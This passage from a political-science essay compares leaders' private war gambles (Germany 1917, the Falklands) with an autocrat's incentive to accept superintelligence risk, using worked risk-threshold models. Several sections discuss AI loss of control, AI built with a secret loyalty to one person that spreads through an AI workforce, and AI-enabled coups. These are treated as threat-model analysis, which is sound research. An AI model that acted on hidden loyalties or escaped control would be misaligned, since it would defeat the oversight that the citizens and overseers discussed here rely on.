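The inquiry essentially attributes the decision to an honest mistake by Germany's leaders. A leader who thinks he will probably win is not taking a long shot, even if he then loses badly. Holtzendorff wrote of "an absolute certainty of success". Bethmann Hollweg had called the campaign an all-or-nothing bet in 1916. At the Pless meeting he called it Germany's last card but, according to Herwig, also said its chances were downright favourable.

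He had some reason to change his mind. In March 1916 the navy had offered him a plan based on about 35 submarines of the larger types, and he had calculated that the enemy could replace much of the shipping they sank with new ships and seized German ones. By February 1917 the navy had 111 submarines, and he told the Reichstag that this growth was the most important change since the previous spring. But only about 32 could be on patrol at any time, and a 1914 naval study had estimated that a campaign around Britain would need a total of at least 222.

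Other evidence suggests that the leaders knew the odds were worse than the memorandum claimed. When the Chancellor asked what would become of Germany if the admirals were wrong, the naval staff asked what position he expected to be in by autumn if he left the submarines unused, rather than defending their forecast. Ludendorff, Hindenburg's deputy, said in early 1917 that he did not expect to bring England to its knees and hoped only that a shortage of shipping would make it ready for a sensible peace. Karl Helfferich, the Vice-Chancellor, had warned in August 1916 that he saw nothing but catastrophe in the campaign.

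Some of these statements come from memoirs published after the defeat, when a general might rather be remembered for taking a desperate risk than for believing a bad forecast. The Admiralty's question appears in the memoirs of Austria's foreign minister, who had his own reasons to show that he had been sceptical.

The mistake may also not have been entirely honest. The inquiry found that the navy had mostly consulted known supporters of the campaign and nobody from the shipping trade. Herwig adds that Holtzendorff tied the campaign to the navy's survival, since its expensive battle fleet had spent most of the war in port. An admiral who needs a role for his service may come to believe a forecast that gives it one. Such a private stake differs from the nation's, but it isn't a fear of losing office.

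Another explanation is that the generals had taken control of policy. In October 1916 the Reichstag resolved that the Chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, should follow the army command's judgment on submarines, and promised its support if the army chose to go ahead. The day before the meeting at Pless, the military chiefs agreed to have him replaced if he would not cooperate. He gave way. In July 1917 the Emperor at first refused to dismiss him, but Ludendorff and Hindenburg then offered their resignations, and Bethmann Hollweg lost office.

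This makes it hard to say whose gamble it was. Goemans and Fey treat "Germany's leaders" as one person with one fate, but the men at Pless had different things to lose. Bethmann Hollweg risked losing his office if he opposed the campaign, so he had a selfish reason to agree to it even if he thought it would fail. The threat to him came from the generals rather than from voters or a revolution. The Emperor might have lost his throne after a poor peace. Hindenburg and Ludendorff pushed hardest for the campaign, yet they were popular heroes, and it is not clear that a compromise would have ruined them.

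The generals' influence explains who decided, but not why they wanted the campaign. They argued that time favoured the enemy. Holtzendorff wrote that unless Germany won before August 1917, the war would end in exhaustion, which would be fatal for the country. If he was right, even an unselfish government might have taken the risk.

Suppose, with invented figures, that slow exhaustion was worth minus 50 to Germany, and that the submarine campaign had a 40% chance of a victory worth 20 and a 60% chance of a total defeat worth minus 60. The campaign was then worth minus 28 on average, so the nation should have preferred it to exhaustion. But a compromise peace worth minus 10 would have been better than either. The case that Germany's leaders gambled selfishly therefore depends on whether such a peace was available.

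The inquiry thought that talks, at least, were possible. Wilson was pressing for them, and the Pope had passed on word that the enemy might negotiate if Germany said something about its terms, especially on Belgium. The Federal Reserve Board had warned American banks against buying more British securities, which threatened Britain's ability to pay for food and munitions. Helfferich, who had opposed the campaign, thought the inquiry was quite wrong. In his memoirs he said only a broken Germany could accept the enemy's published terms. He also wrote that it would have taken the bitterest struggles at home to get Germans to accept even a return to the pre-war borders, which gives Goemans and Fey some support.

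Nobody can settle this, because Germany never tested an acceptable offer. The terms it sent Wilson on 29 January arrived with the announcement of the submarine campaign. The belief about time was also wrong in at least one respect, because Russia's monarchy collapsed in March 1917, a few weeks after the campaign began, and Germany might have faced a much weaker coalition if it had waited.

The Reichstag's resolution suggests that the nation would have accepted the gamble. There was no majority for a compromise peace, and the public was enthusiastic about submarines. But the Reichstag did not know how poor the army thought its prospects were on land, or that the government had encouraged Wilson's peace move. It also had not seen the warnings from Germans who knew America. Franz von Papen, the former military attaché in Washington, had told the army's chief of staff that Germany would lose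 the war if the United States joined the enemy. When he wanted to explain American resources to the press, the army's head of information stopped him. A well-informed Reichstag might have voted differently, and the inquiry left that question open.

### Argentina and the Falklands

Argentina's seizure of the Falkland Islands in April 1982 is probably the most familiar example of a war started for domestic purposes. The military junta had ruled since 1976 and killed thousands of its opponents. General Leopoldo Galtieri became president in December 1981, when the economy was shrinking and inflation was above 100%. On 30 March police broke up a large protest led by trade unions in Buenos Aires. Three days later Argentine troops landed on the islands, and cheering crowds filled the same streets in Buenos Aires.

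The junta decided to invade on 26 March, before the big protest, so the decision cannot have been a panicked response to the crowds. It had begun planning an invasion months earlier and meant to carry it out later in the year, but brought the date forward after a dispute in March over Argentine scrap-metal workers on the British island of South Georgia. The junta may still have had a domestic motive, since the economic crisis and the unions' growing boldness were already plain when it made the decision.

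A more serious problem for the gamble account is that the junta does not seem to have expected a war. Galtieri said afterwards that he had thought a British military response very unlikely. Britain had announced it would withdraw its only naval patrol ship from the area, and had earlier discussed handing over sovereignty and leasing the islands back. The junta also hoped that the United States would stay neutral.

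Argentina's preparations support Galtieri's account. A government that expected to fight Britain would have waited, because within months the southern winter would have made a British expedition much harder, and Britain was planning to give up both of the aircraft carriers it later sent. Argentina had also received only five of the fourteen French strike aircraft it had ordered, and only five of the missiles that went with them. Its original plan was to land, leave a small garrison and negotiate.

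If the junta expected an easy success, it was not knowingly taking a long shot, though it may still have had a diversionary motive. In the earlier model of Richards and her colleagues, an incompetent leader does best with an easy operation that the public believes is hard, and the junta may have thought that taking the Falklands was such an operation.

Scholars also disagree about the junta's motive. Levy and Vakili (1992), in *Diversionary Action by Authoritarian Regimes*, argue that the junta was worried about divisions within the armed forces as well as public discontent. Recovering the islands was one goal the services could agree on. Fravel (2010), in *The Limits of Diversion*, doubts that domestic trouble was the main cause. He gives more weight to the junta's belief that Britain was stalling in the sovereignty talks and might soon strengthen its hold on the islands.

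"Gambling for resurrection" better describes the junta's position a few weeks later, when a British fleet was on its way and the junta knew it might have to fight. It could have withdrawn under one of the settlements that American and Peruvian mediators proposed, but after the celebrations of April a withdrawal would have humiliated it. Holding the islands gave it some chance of survival. Even then, though, the junta may have overestimated its chances, and its three members found it hard to agree on any concession. The garrison surrendered on 14 June, Galtieri lost power within days, and a military court later sentenced him to twelve years in prison for his conduct of the war.

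### Leaders who are to blame for the war

Critics can object that scholars choose cases like these to suit their argument. A broader test would compare leaders in similar wars who have more or less to fear from defeat. For example, it could compare leaders who took their countries into a war with those who, like the successor in the earlier example, inherited one.

*The Decider's Dilemma* (Croco 2011) compares culpable leaders with other leaders in wars between states. Croco classed a leader as culpable if he was in power when his country entered the war or came from the same political camp as the leader who was. Her results support the idea that publics punish culpable leaders who do badly in war and largely spare leaders who aren't culpable. They also suggest that culpable leaders hold out for better outcomes.

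The second finding is harder to interpret. Leaders usually start wars they expect to win, while successors often take over because a war is going badly, so culpable leaders would get better results even if they took no extra risks.

*Leader Incentives and the Termination of Civil War* (Prorok 2013) tests the idea on civil wars, using data on government and rebel leaders in a random sample of conflicts worldwide between 1980 and 2010. Wars were less likely to end while a culpable leader was in power, and culpable leaders were less likely to make concessions. Their wars were also more likely to end in total defeat or major victory. As the theory assumes, culpable leaders were more likely to be punished after performing poorly.

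The finding on extreme results is the most useful here, because stubbornness alone would explain longer wars, while gambling should also produce more big wins and more disasters. Still, a leader who refuses every compromise can only win or lose, so the extreme results may follow from that refusal and not be separate evidence of a preference for risky strategies.

*Led Astray* (Prorok 2018) extends this work to all rebel and state leaders in civil conflicts between 1980 and 2011, and again finds that wars last longer under leaders responsible for them. Prorok expects the effect to be strongest for leaders most exposed to punishment, including rebel leaders and state leaders at high risk.

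Reverse causation is possible, since a rebel movement that has decided to make peace may first remove the leader who started the war. His successor would then look like the cause of a peace that was coming anyway. In the dissertation, Prorok addresses this by comparing matched cases and by examining when a movement switches to a leader who bears no blame for the war. But matching can only account for differences that a researcher has measured, and a movement's private wish for peace is hard to measure.

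Her detailed case is Angola, where Jonas Savimbi led the rebel movement UNITA. Peace efforts failed in 1989, after the Bicesse agreement of 1991, and again after the Lusaka agreement of 1994. Savimbi fought on as his chances dwindled. Government troops killed him in February 2002, and UNITA signed a ceasefire six weeks later. Prorok argues that he feared punishment from both the government and rivals inside UNITA. But UNITA was close to military collapse by the time he died, and diamonds had earlier given it the money to keep fighting. It also had reason to doubt that the government would honour a deal. The quick ceasefire after his death suggests that Savimbi was an obstacle to peace, but we can't tell from it how much he resisted out of fear for his own safety.

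### What a case has to show

A decision counts as a gamble for resurrection only if the leader knew the odds were poor, the nation would probably have refused the gamble if it had known what he knew, and he chose it out of concern for his own fate.

Without the first condition, any disaster would count as a gamble for resurrection. To show that a case meets it, a historian needs evidence from before the result was known, such as an intelligence estimate the leader accepted or a private remark that contradicted his public confidence. Argentina's landing does not meet this condition. Germany's campaign partly does, since its leaders expected American entry and some of them doubted the navy's promise, but several seem to have thought the campaign would probably work.

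The second condition excludes risks that a country would sensibly run. Popular enthusiasm is poor evidence of whether a risk was sensible when the government controls what people hear, as Germany's did over submarines. A better test is what alternatives the nation had. Germany's alternatives depended on whether Wilson could have delivered a tolerable peace, so historians' views of his mediation matter a great deal to the theory.

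The third condition is the hardest to verify, because leaders rarely write down that they are risking the country to save themselves. It requires that the leader expected to do worse personally under the safer policy and would probably have chosen differently if he had been secure. Germany's rulers feared for the old order, but the men who pressed hardest for the submarine campaign were not the ones a compromise most clearly threatened. A mid-war change of leader can provide better evidence if the new leader has the same army and information and differs mainly in not being to blame for the war.

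## The case that an autocrat would accept an AI risk his nation would refuse

Anyone who studies the meeting at Pless has to ask which of several men was gambling and what each had to lose. Most models of a race to build superintelligence leave out this question because they treat each state as a single actor, so they cannot show whether a ruler would take an AI gamble that his nation would refuse. An AI gamble is a decision to build or deploy very powerful AI sooner or with fewer safeguards, accepting a higher risk of catastrophe for a chance at a large gain.

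### What models of an AI race assume

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to put their own survival first. A state that built superintelligence could dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, but everyone would be in danger if people could no longer direct, correct or shut it down. Rivals therefore have reason to sabotage any project that comes close to succeeding.

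Hendrycks and colleagues also think that officials who fear falling behind might tolerate a more than 10% risk of losing control of AI. For comparison, they cite the physicist Arthur Compton, who would accept at most a three in a million chance that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. These officials take the risk because they fear for their country. But Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that AI surveillance might make a totalitarian regime unshakable, and a ruler could want that for his own sake.

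Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race to superintelligence is a mistake even if we accept two assumptions that people who favour a race usually make. These are that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. They argue that a race could bring war, loss of control, or a concentration of power at home that liberal democracy would not survive, so each state should prefer mutual restraint and race only if it expects the other to.

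The few people in control of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their country. Katzke and Futerman rightly treat this concentration of power as a danger to the nation, but a ruler who expects to be one of those few may see it as the main reason to race.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a report for the research organisation RAND, give the race a simple mathematical form. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated pace towards AI that can do most or all work of economic or military value. The country that gets there first receives A, and the other receives B. If either accelerates, both bear a cost c, which stands for the extra risk of catastrophe. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is below one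 half. Each country will accelerate whatever the other does when

(0.5 − x) × (A − B) > c

Both would be better off if neither accelerated, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the left side, mutual restraint becomes stable, although mutual racing is stable too.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40, x is 0.3 and c is 20. The left side is then 12, so two countries that trust each other can both hold back. Now suppose finishing first is worth an extra 60 to one country's ruler because it would secure his rule. The left side is then 24 for him, and he accelerates even if he is sure the rival will not.

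In a second version of the model, the countries choose again each round until one of them succeeds, and until then they earn smaller returns from ordinary progress. Restraint is easier to sustain when success is unlikely to come soon, because the countries can expect to collect those returns for a long time. If each round has a 90% chance of passing without success, a country can expect nine more rounds of returns. A ruler who also has an even chance of losing power each round can expect less than one, so he has little reason to protect an arrangement that will mostly benefit his successor.

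Abraham and colleagues list eleven assumptions that later work could change, for example by allowing unequal payoffs between countries, differing perceptions of the risk, or more than two players in the race. The list does not include the assumption that a leader's payoffs match his country's. Fearon's account of war also left out leaders' private stakes, and adding them could change its conclusions.

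### The highest risk a person would accept

A person's acceptance threshold is the highest chance of catastrophe at which he would still prefer the gamble to the status quo. Let S be the value of the status quo to him and V the value of success, and count catastrophe as zero. A gamble with a risk x of catastrophe is worth (1 − x) × V on average, so he accepts it if x is below

1 − S/V

In an example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it expects a 20% chance that China will build one, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. Holding back therefore gives it an 80% chance of an acceptable result. If success is worth no more than that acceptable result, S/V is 0.8 and the threshold is 20%. The 10% risk is below the threshold, so the United States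 goes ahead.

Suppose a ruler has a 20% chance of keeping power if he does nothing. Success would keep him in power for certain, and he regards overthrow as no better than catastrophe. His S/V is 0.2, so he accepts a risk of up to 80%. If the actual risk is 50%, he launches, although a nation with a threshold of 20% would refuse.

His threshold is this high partly because his punishment is truncated, so a failed gamble would leave him no worse off than being overthrown. If he could instead go into a comfortable exile worth half as much to him as power, the status quo would be worth 0.6 and his threshold would fall from 80% to 40%. If overthrow were again worth nothing, but success gave him only an even chance of keeping power, his threshold would be 60%.

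The nation's threshold may be well below 20%, because citizens may not want what the ruler would do with success. Suppose they value the status quo at 0.8 but success at only 0.7, because success would make their ruler impossible to remove. They would then refuse to launch even with no risk of catastrophe. Models based only on the technology's danger can leave out this kind of disagreement, since a ruler and his citizens may agree completely about the danger.

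### Rule without soldiers, police and officials

The people most able to overthrow a ruler are often those he depends on. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) observes that even dictators need a coalition of supporters to run the state and prevent uprisings. If AI that obeyed the dictator could do this work, he would no longer need these supporters. In selectorate theory's terms, his winning coalition could shrink almost to nothing.

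*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains how this dependence restrains governments today. If a government does too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its soldiers and police, those soldiers and police may overthrow it, or stand aside while someone else does. They can also refuse particular orders. Automated forces would weaken both restraints, and AI surveillance might let a state predict protests and stop them before they had any effect.

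A ruler with such forces could keep the money he now spends on his supporters, but a threatened ruler would probably care more about his own safety. A victory in war may protect him from his officers for a few years, while forces that obeyed only him could end the danger of a coup for the rest of his life. Success would bring him a much larger and longer-lasting gain than the gambles for survival in earlier sections, so he has reason to accept worse odds.

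The same technology could also help someone else remove him. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that a traditional coup needs many conspirators, while a small group with very advanced AI might manage without them. In its scenario, a company executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's newest system and gradually start using it for their own ends. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) summarises a related warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that someone could build AI with a secret loyalty to one person. A few compromised systems could then pass that loyalty to a whole AI workforce. They think the greatest danger comes from the leaders of AI projects.

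An autocrat who replaces his guards with machines therefore has to trust the people who built the machines. How much this deters him depends on how secure he is. If he sees a 30% chance that the system will obey someone else, the value of success falls from 1 to 0.7. The ruler with a 20% chance of keeping power would still accept a risk of up to 71%. One with an 80% chance would refuse to launch at any risk, because he is safer with his human guards.

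A stronger objection is that a ruler may not need superintelligence to keep power. Cameras, armed drones and software that tracks dissidents could give him much of the same protection with far less risk of catastrophe. If these weaker systems raise his chance of keeping power from 20% to 60%, the highest risk of catastrophe he would accept from superintelligence falls from 80% to 40%. Automation gives him a reason to gamble on superintelligence only if weaker AI cannot make him safe, or if he fears that a foreign rival will get superintelligence first.

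International restraint might also be less of an obstacle to an autocrat than to other leaders. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) warns that a pause in AI development with an exemption for national security could push the work into the military, which he thinks could reduce democratic oversight and raise the risk of AI-assisted coups. An autocrat who wanted automated forces could use such an exemption to keep building them.

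### Credit for being first

A ruler may want superintelligence so that he is remembered as the man who brought it about. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as personal reasons some people might have for hurrying. Suppose a ruler shares his nation's values, with S at 0.8 and V at 1, but the credit for success is worth a further 0.6 to him. Success is then worth 1.6 to him, and his threshold rises from 20% to 50%. The nation runs this extra risk even if he is in no danger of losing office.

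A ruler who wants credit also has more to lose by waiting, because the credit goes mainly to whoever is in power when the project succeeds. Suppose that waiting ten years would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 30% to 10%, and that the nation would lose nothing by the delay. The nation should wait, because that raises the chance of success from 70% to 90%. But suppose the ruler has only a 30% chance of still being in power by then, and that success is worth 1 to him, plus 0.6 if he gets the credit. Launching now is worth 0.7 × 1.6 = 1.12 to him, while waiting is worth 0.9 × (1 + 0.3 × 0.6), or about 1.06, so he launches now.

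Other leaders might feel this way too. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström suspects that glory and ambition motivate Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, more than commercial incentives do. He infers this from the tone of Amodei's writing, which is weak evidence of motive. If the motive exists at all, an elected president or a company founder could also have it, but an autocrat may have nobody who can overrule him.

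A wish to be remembered can also make a ruler careful, because a catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to remember him. The same wish gives him a reason to gamble mainly when he has achieved little so far or expects his successors to discredit him.

### A longer life

Superintelligence might also let a ruler live much longer. Bostrom gives the fullest analysis of this possibility, though he writes about people in general, not rulers. He compares developing AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, rather than to Russian roulette as critics often do, because everyone now alive will die of something if medicine does not improve.

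His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without it, which is roughly the gap between world life expectancy and the median age. If the launch succeeds, he assumes that new medicine will keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Launching therefore increases life expectancy when

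(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk x below about 97%, which is the acceptance threshold when S is 40 and V is 1,400.

Bostrom's simple model shows only that life expectancy would rise at any risk below 97%, if the assumptions are right. He has told critics that it is not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable. His later models allow for risk aversion, a preference for benefits that come sooner, and safety research that reduces the risk over time. He also says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

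In the simple model, an old ruler has only a slightly higher threshold than his citizens, even though he has fewer years to lose. A person with 40 years left has a threshold of 97.1%, and a person with 12 years left has one of 99.1%. The difference is small because 12 and 40 years are both tiny compared with 1,400.

This result depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as next year. In another of his models, Bostrom discounts future years at 3% a year. The value of a life with a constant yearly risk of death is then 1 divided by the sum of that risk and the discount rate. Forty expected years are worth 18.2, twelve are worth 8.8, and 1,400 are worth only 32.6. The thresholds become 44% for the citizen and 73% for the ruler, so age now matters a good deal.

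But citizens may gain from success in other ways. If success doubled the quality of an ordinary person's life, while the ruler already lived in a palace and gained only extra years, the citizen's threshold would rise to 72%, close to the ruler's.

All these figures assume that everybody gets the treatment. Bostrom notes that people who take part in a successful launch might gain far more than others, but he does not examine that question in his paper. It may be the most important question when comparing a ruler with his nation. The table uses his figures to show what happens if the ruler is sure of treatment and his citizens are not.

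| Assumptions | Threshold of a citizen with 40 years left | Threshold of a ruler with 12 years left |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally, everyone gets treatment | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Future years discounted at 3%, everyone gets treatment | 44% | 73% |
| Same discount, and citizens' quality of life doubles | 72% | 73% |
| All years count equally, 10% of citizens get treatment | 77% | 99.1% |
| All years count equally, 1% of citizens get treatment | 25% | 99.1% |
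| All years count equally, one citizen in 1,000 gets treatment | 3% | 99.1% |

In the simple model, the risks that the ruler and the citizen would accept differ by two percentage points if everyone gets the treatment, and by 96 if only one citizen in a thousand does. In the second case, the citizen faces the same chance of dying in the catastrophe but has almost no chance of the long life that was supposed to justify the risk.

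A ruler might still share the treatment, because a drug may cost little to make once scientists have developed it, and people who stay healthy are more productive. But a ruler who no longer depended on human soldiers or workers would have less reason to keep people healthy, or to fear their anger if he withheld treatment. Access would also be an extremely valuable private good, and he might prefer to give it only to loyal supporters, as the governments in Bates's study did with subsidised fertiliser.

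Safety from overthrow and a longer life are also worth much more to a ruler together than separately. Suppose he has 12 years left to live, faces a 15% risk of overthrow each year, and cares only about how long he rules. He can expect to rule for about 4.3 more years. Life extension alone would raise this only to 6.6 years, because he would still face the same yearly risk of overthrow. Security alone would raise it to 12 years, and both together would raise it to 1,400, making his threshold for accepting AI risk 99.7%. Few rulers can be this single-minded, but the example shows why estimating each benefit separately could understate the temptation.

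### How age changes the value of waiting

Besides launching now or never, a ruler can usually wait while researchers make the technology safer. His age matters to the decision to wait even if he values later years as much as earlier ones.

In the earlier case, waiting ten years reduces the risk from 30% to 10%. An old ruler with a 63% chance of living that long has a 57% chance (0.63 × 0.9) of reaching the new era if he waits and a 70% chance if he launches now, so he should launch. A younger citizen with a 97% chance of living ten more years should wait, because waiting raises his chance from 70% to 87%.

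The survival rates here are rough assumptions for a man in his early seventies and one in his late thirties. Actual rates would vary with country, health and medical care. Small errors would not change either man's choice, because the two options are equal when the chance of living ten years is 78%. Bostrom's assumption of a constant 2.5% yearly risk of death gives almost exactly that figure. A person with that risk would hardly mind whether the launch came now or in ten years, while the old ruler and the younger citizen would disagree strongly.

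Ten years may not be the best delay for any of them. In Bostrom's timing model, let m₀ be a person's yearly risk of death before the launch, m₁ the risk after a successful one, and r the yearly rate at which safety work reduces the risk of catastrophe. The best time to launch is when the risk of catastrophe has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Someone with a high risk of dying soon should accept more danger from AI, because he may not live to benefit from further safety work. The table applies this rule to the example, where the danger from AI starts at 30% and falls by about a tenth each year.

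| Person | Yearly risk of death before launch | Best delay | Risk of catastrophe at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old ruler | 4.6% | 3 months | 29% |
| Bostrom's average person | 2.5% | 4.6 years | 18% |
| Younger citizen | 0.3% | 24 years | 2% |

The model holds each person's risk of death constant, but that risk rises with age, so the younger citizen should probably launch somewhat sooner than the table suggests. Even so, the old ruler would accept a risk many times higher than the citizen would. The elderly and the sick among his citizens would agree with him, as Bostrom notes, so the difference between ruler and nation is smaller in a country with an old population.

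The disagreement also shrinks if safety work is fast. Suppose the risk halves every six months. The old ruler would then wait about 1.6 years and launch at a risk of 3%, while the younger citizen would wait 3.7 years and launch at about 0.2%. Bostrom expects safety work to go fastest just after researchers have a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because they can then test the real system and use it to help. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing briefly. If he is right, even a selfish old ruler has good reason to allow a pause of a year or two.

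Fear of overthrow would shorten that pause more than old age does. Suppose the old ruler also faces a yearly risk of violent overthrow of about 20%, which a successful launch would end. If safety work is slow, he launches immediately at any risk below 69%. If the risk halves every six months, he waits only six months and launches at 15%, while a secure ruler of the same age would wait until it fell to 3%. As in gambling for resurrection, a ruler who may be gone next year gets little benefit from making next year's launch safer.

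A ruler who mainly wants a longer life could fund medical research, or narrower AI for biology, instead of gambling on superintelligence. Such research may come too late for a man of 73, but it would not put everyone else at risk. Bostrom points out that effective anti-ageing treatment from another source would also make it worthwhile to delay superintelligence for longer. If people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, most could expect to survive a 50-year delay, and it might make sense to spend that time on safety.

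### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people alive today. Most parents and many other people want humanity to continue after their own deaths, and this matters a great deal when the risk is extinction. Bostrom states this restriction explicitly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. Häggström replies that this lets Bostrom draw attention to a reckless conclusion while denying that he recommends it.

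He also objects that Bostrom measures the length and quality of people's lives instead of asking what they want. He guesses that most people would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live to 1,000. Many people plausibly care about things the model leaves out, such as seeing their children grow up in a world they recognise.

Some readers have objected to a related implication of a footnote in which Bostrom says that the risk of catastrophe could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. In the simple model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, as long as the survivors get their 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would condemn a government that killed 97% of its people to lengthen the lives of the rest. Yet for anyone who cares whether humanity continues, gambling with everyone's life is even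 worse, because it will probably leave no survivors.

Bostrom has answered that this way of counting is only one part of a complete moral view, but that its implications are still useful to work out. He also points out that randomly killing people may be wrong in ways that allowing a risky technology is not. These answers are reasonable for a philosophical paper, but they do not make the model a good guide to what a nation should do.

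Most of these objections matter much less for predicting what a selfish ruler would do. A model that ignores future generations, other people's wishes and their consent may describe him quite well. The gap between him and his nation may also be wider than the model implies, because the objections lower the nation's threshold for acceptable risk without necessarily changing his.

The model can be extended to include concern for humanity's survival. With a 3% discount rate and treatment for everyone, the citizen's threshold is 44% and the ruler's is 73%. Suppose the citizen values humanity's survival as much as the rest of his own life, so that he would be just willing to die to prevent extinction. This adds 18.2 to the value of both the status quo and success, and lowers his threshold to 28%. The ruler's threshold stays at 73% if he cares only about himself.

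Häggström's remaining objection is that nobody should launch superintelligence without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. He thinks requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban. Bostrom does not discuss consent. A democratic government might at least have to defend its decision at an election before the launch, while an autocrat could go ahead without asking his own citizens or anyone else. Häggström therefore worries less about the mathematics than about powerful people who might treat Bostrom's paper as a guide to policy.

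The calculation exactly fits only a very selfish ruler. Bostrom notes that an old person who loves a grandchild may prefer a slower timetable than self-interest alone would suggest. If the ruler in the extended example valued humanity's survival as much as the citizen does, his threshold would fall from 73% to 47%. That is still above the citizen's 28%, because the ruler has less of his own life to lose, but the gap between them would shrink by more than half.

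## The case that an autocrat would be more cautious than his nation

The rulers who accepted high risks in these examples were old, in danger of overthrow or eager for credit. A ruler who is none of these has little to gain from an AI gamble, because he is safe in office and already lives as well as money allows. If the status quo is worth 95% as much to him as success would be, S/V is 0.95 and his acceptance threshold is 5%. The nation in the earlier example had a threshold of 20%, so at a risk of 10% its citizens would choose to launch but he would not.

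Citizens may well have more to gain from superintelligence than an autocrat does. It could bring a poor family good doctors and freedom from hard work, which he already has. He could also lose his position above everyone else, which would be no loss to them. Suppose he values a successful launch at 1 if he stays in charge and at 0 if someone else takes over. If there is a 6% chance that success would leave someone else in charge, it is worth only 0.94 to him. If he values his current position at more than that, he would refuse to launch even if the technology were perfectly safe.

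The argument is weaker when the prize is a longer life, because a ruler who is safe from coups still grows old. Under Bostrom's figures, with future years discounted at 3%, a ruler with 12 years left has a threshold of 73% if success is certain to extend his life. His threshold falls to 5% only if he thinks success has about a 2% chance of extending it. A secure but elderly ruler is therefore cautious only if he doubts that the medicine would arrive in time, or does not much want it.

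### Losing control of AI would mean losing power

Most warnings about loss of control concern humanity as a whole, but losing control of a superintelligence would also end a ruler's power, even if nobody died. According to the South China Morning Post, Elon Musk told senior Chinese officials in 2023 that a superintelligence could usurp the Communist Party's power. Tangermann, writing for Futurism, reports that Musk thought the warning had resonated, because "no government wants to find itself unseated by a digital superintelligence". Musk's account is the only evidence of how the officials reacted, and he gave it on the day he unveiled his own AI company.

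The argument doesn't depend on Musk. Suppose a launch has a 70% chance of success, a 10% chance of killing everyone, and a 20% chance that AI stops taking orders but leaves people alive and fairly comfortable. Citizens might value that last outcome at 0.6, compared with 1 for success and 0.8 for the status quo. Launching is then worth 0.82 to them, so they go ahead. The ruler values success and the status quo the same as they do, but a world that no longer obeys him is worth nothing to him. Launching is therefore worth only 0.7 to him, so he refuses.

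*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) accepts that a government can gain control at its people's expense, but points out that both can lose it at once. A ruler therefore can't be sure of gaining the control his people lose. Institutions that rely on people seldom fail everywhere at once; a thousand officers, for example, are unlikely to mutiny on the same morning. But many organisations now rely on the same few AI suppliers, and copies of one AI system could all go wrong for the same reason. By one estimate, three companies accounted for 88% of businesses' use of language models through programming interfaces.

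*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. A ruler controls officials with rewards and punishments, which may not work on an AI agent. Automation could also leave many citizens out of work and resentful of him. The paper calls attempts to motivate AI agents futile, which seems too strong, because developers shape an AI system's behaviour by training it, without paying or threatening it. Nobody knows whether that training would still work on a system far more capable than its trainers.

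Some governments already treat AI as a political danger. In December 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Beijing was taking extraordinary steps to control AI, partly because chatbots might lead people to question the Communist Party (quoted in Political Wire, *China Is Worried AI Threatens Party Rule*, 2025). This is weak evidence of caution about superintelligence, because a government can censor chatbots and still race to build stronger systems for its own use.

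Even a ruler who would refuse a large gamble might lose control gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of small, seemingly sensible decisions to automate, after which switching the systems off would wreck the economy and leave the army outmatched. If each decision carries a 0.5% risk of losing control, a ruler who rejects any single decision with a risk above 5% may accept them all, even though the total risk after forty decisions is about 18%.

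### When failure would kill the ruler

A lost war leaves survivors, often including the leader. Galtieri went to prison and the German Emperor went into exile. An AI catastrophe might leave nobody alive, so for a ruler it would be no worse than losing power only if he expected his enemies to kill him anyway. Only 17% of leaders who lost office by force were killed.

The invented weights used earlier illustrate how much this matters. On that scale, a leader removed by force would lose about 27 on average, including the loss of office, while one who died in office would lose 60. The table assumes that a successful launch would make him completely safe and that a failed one would kill him.

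| What he expects if he does not launch | His average loss | Highest risk of catastrophe he accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of overthrow, with the usual mix of fates | 2.7 | 4.5% |
| 80% chance of overthrow, with the usual mix of fates | 22 | 36% |
| 80% chance of overthrow, followed by certain death | 48 | 80% |

The last row matches the ruler in the previous section who regarded overthrow as no better than catastrophe. If he faces only the usual mix of exile, prison and death, his threshold falls from 80% to 36%, which is still above the nation's 20%. On these figures, a ruler is more cautious than his nation only if his chance of overthrow is below about 44%. A greater fear of death makes him more cautious. If he counts death as a loss of 100 instead of 50, his threshold falls from 36% to 26%.

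A ruler may not think the historical average applies to him. A ruler who has executed his rivals, for example, has reason to expect worse than exile if their friends take power.

### The guardianship dilemma

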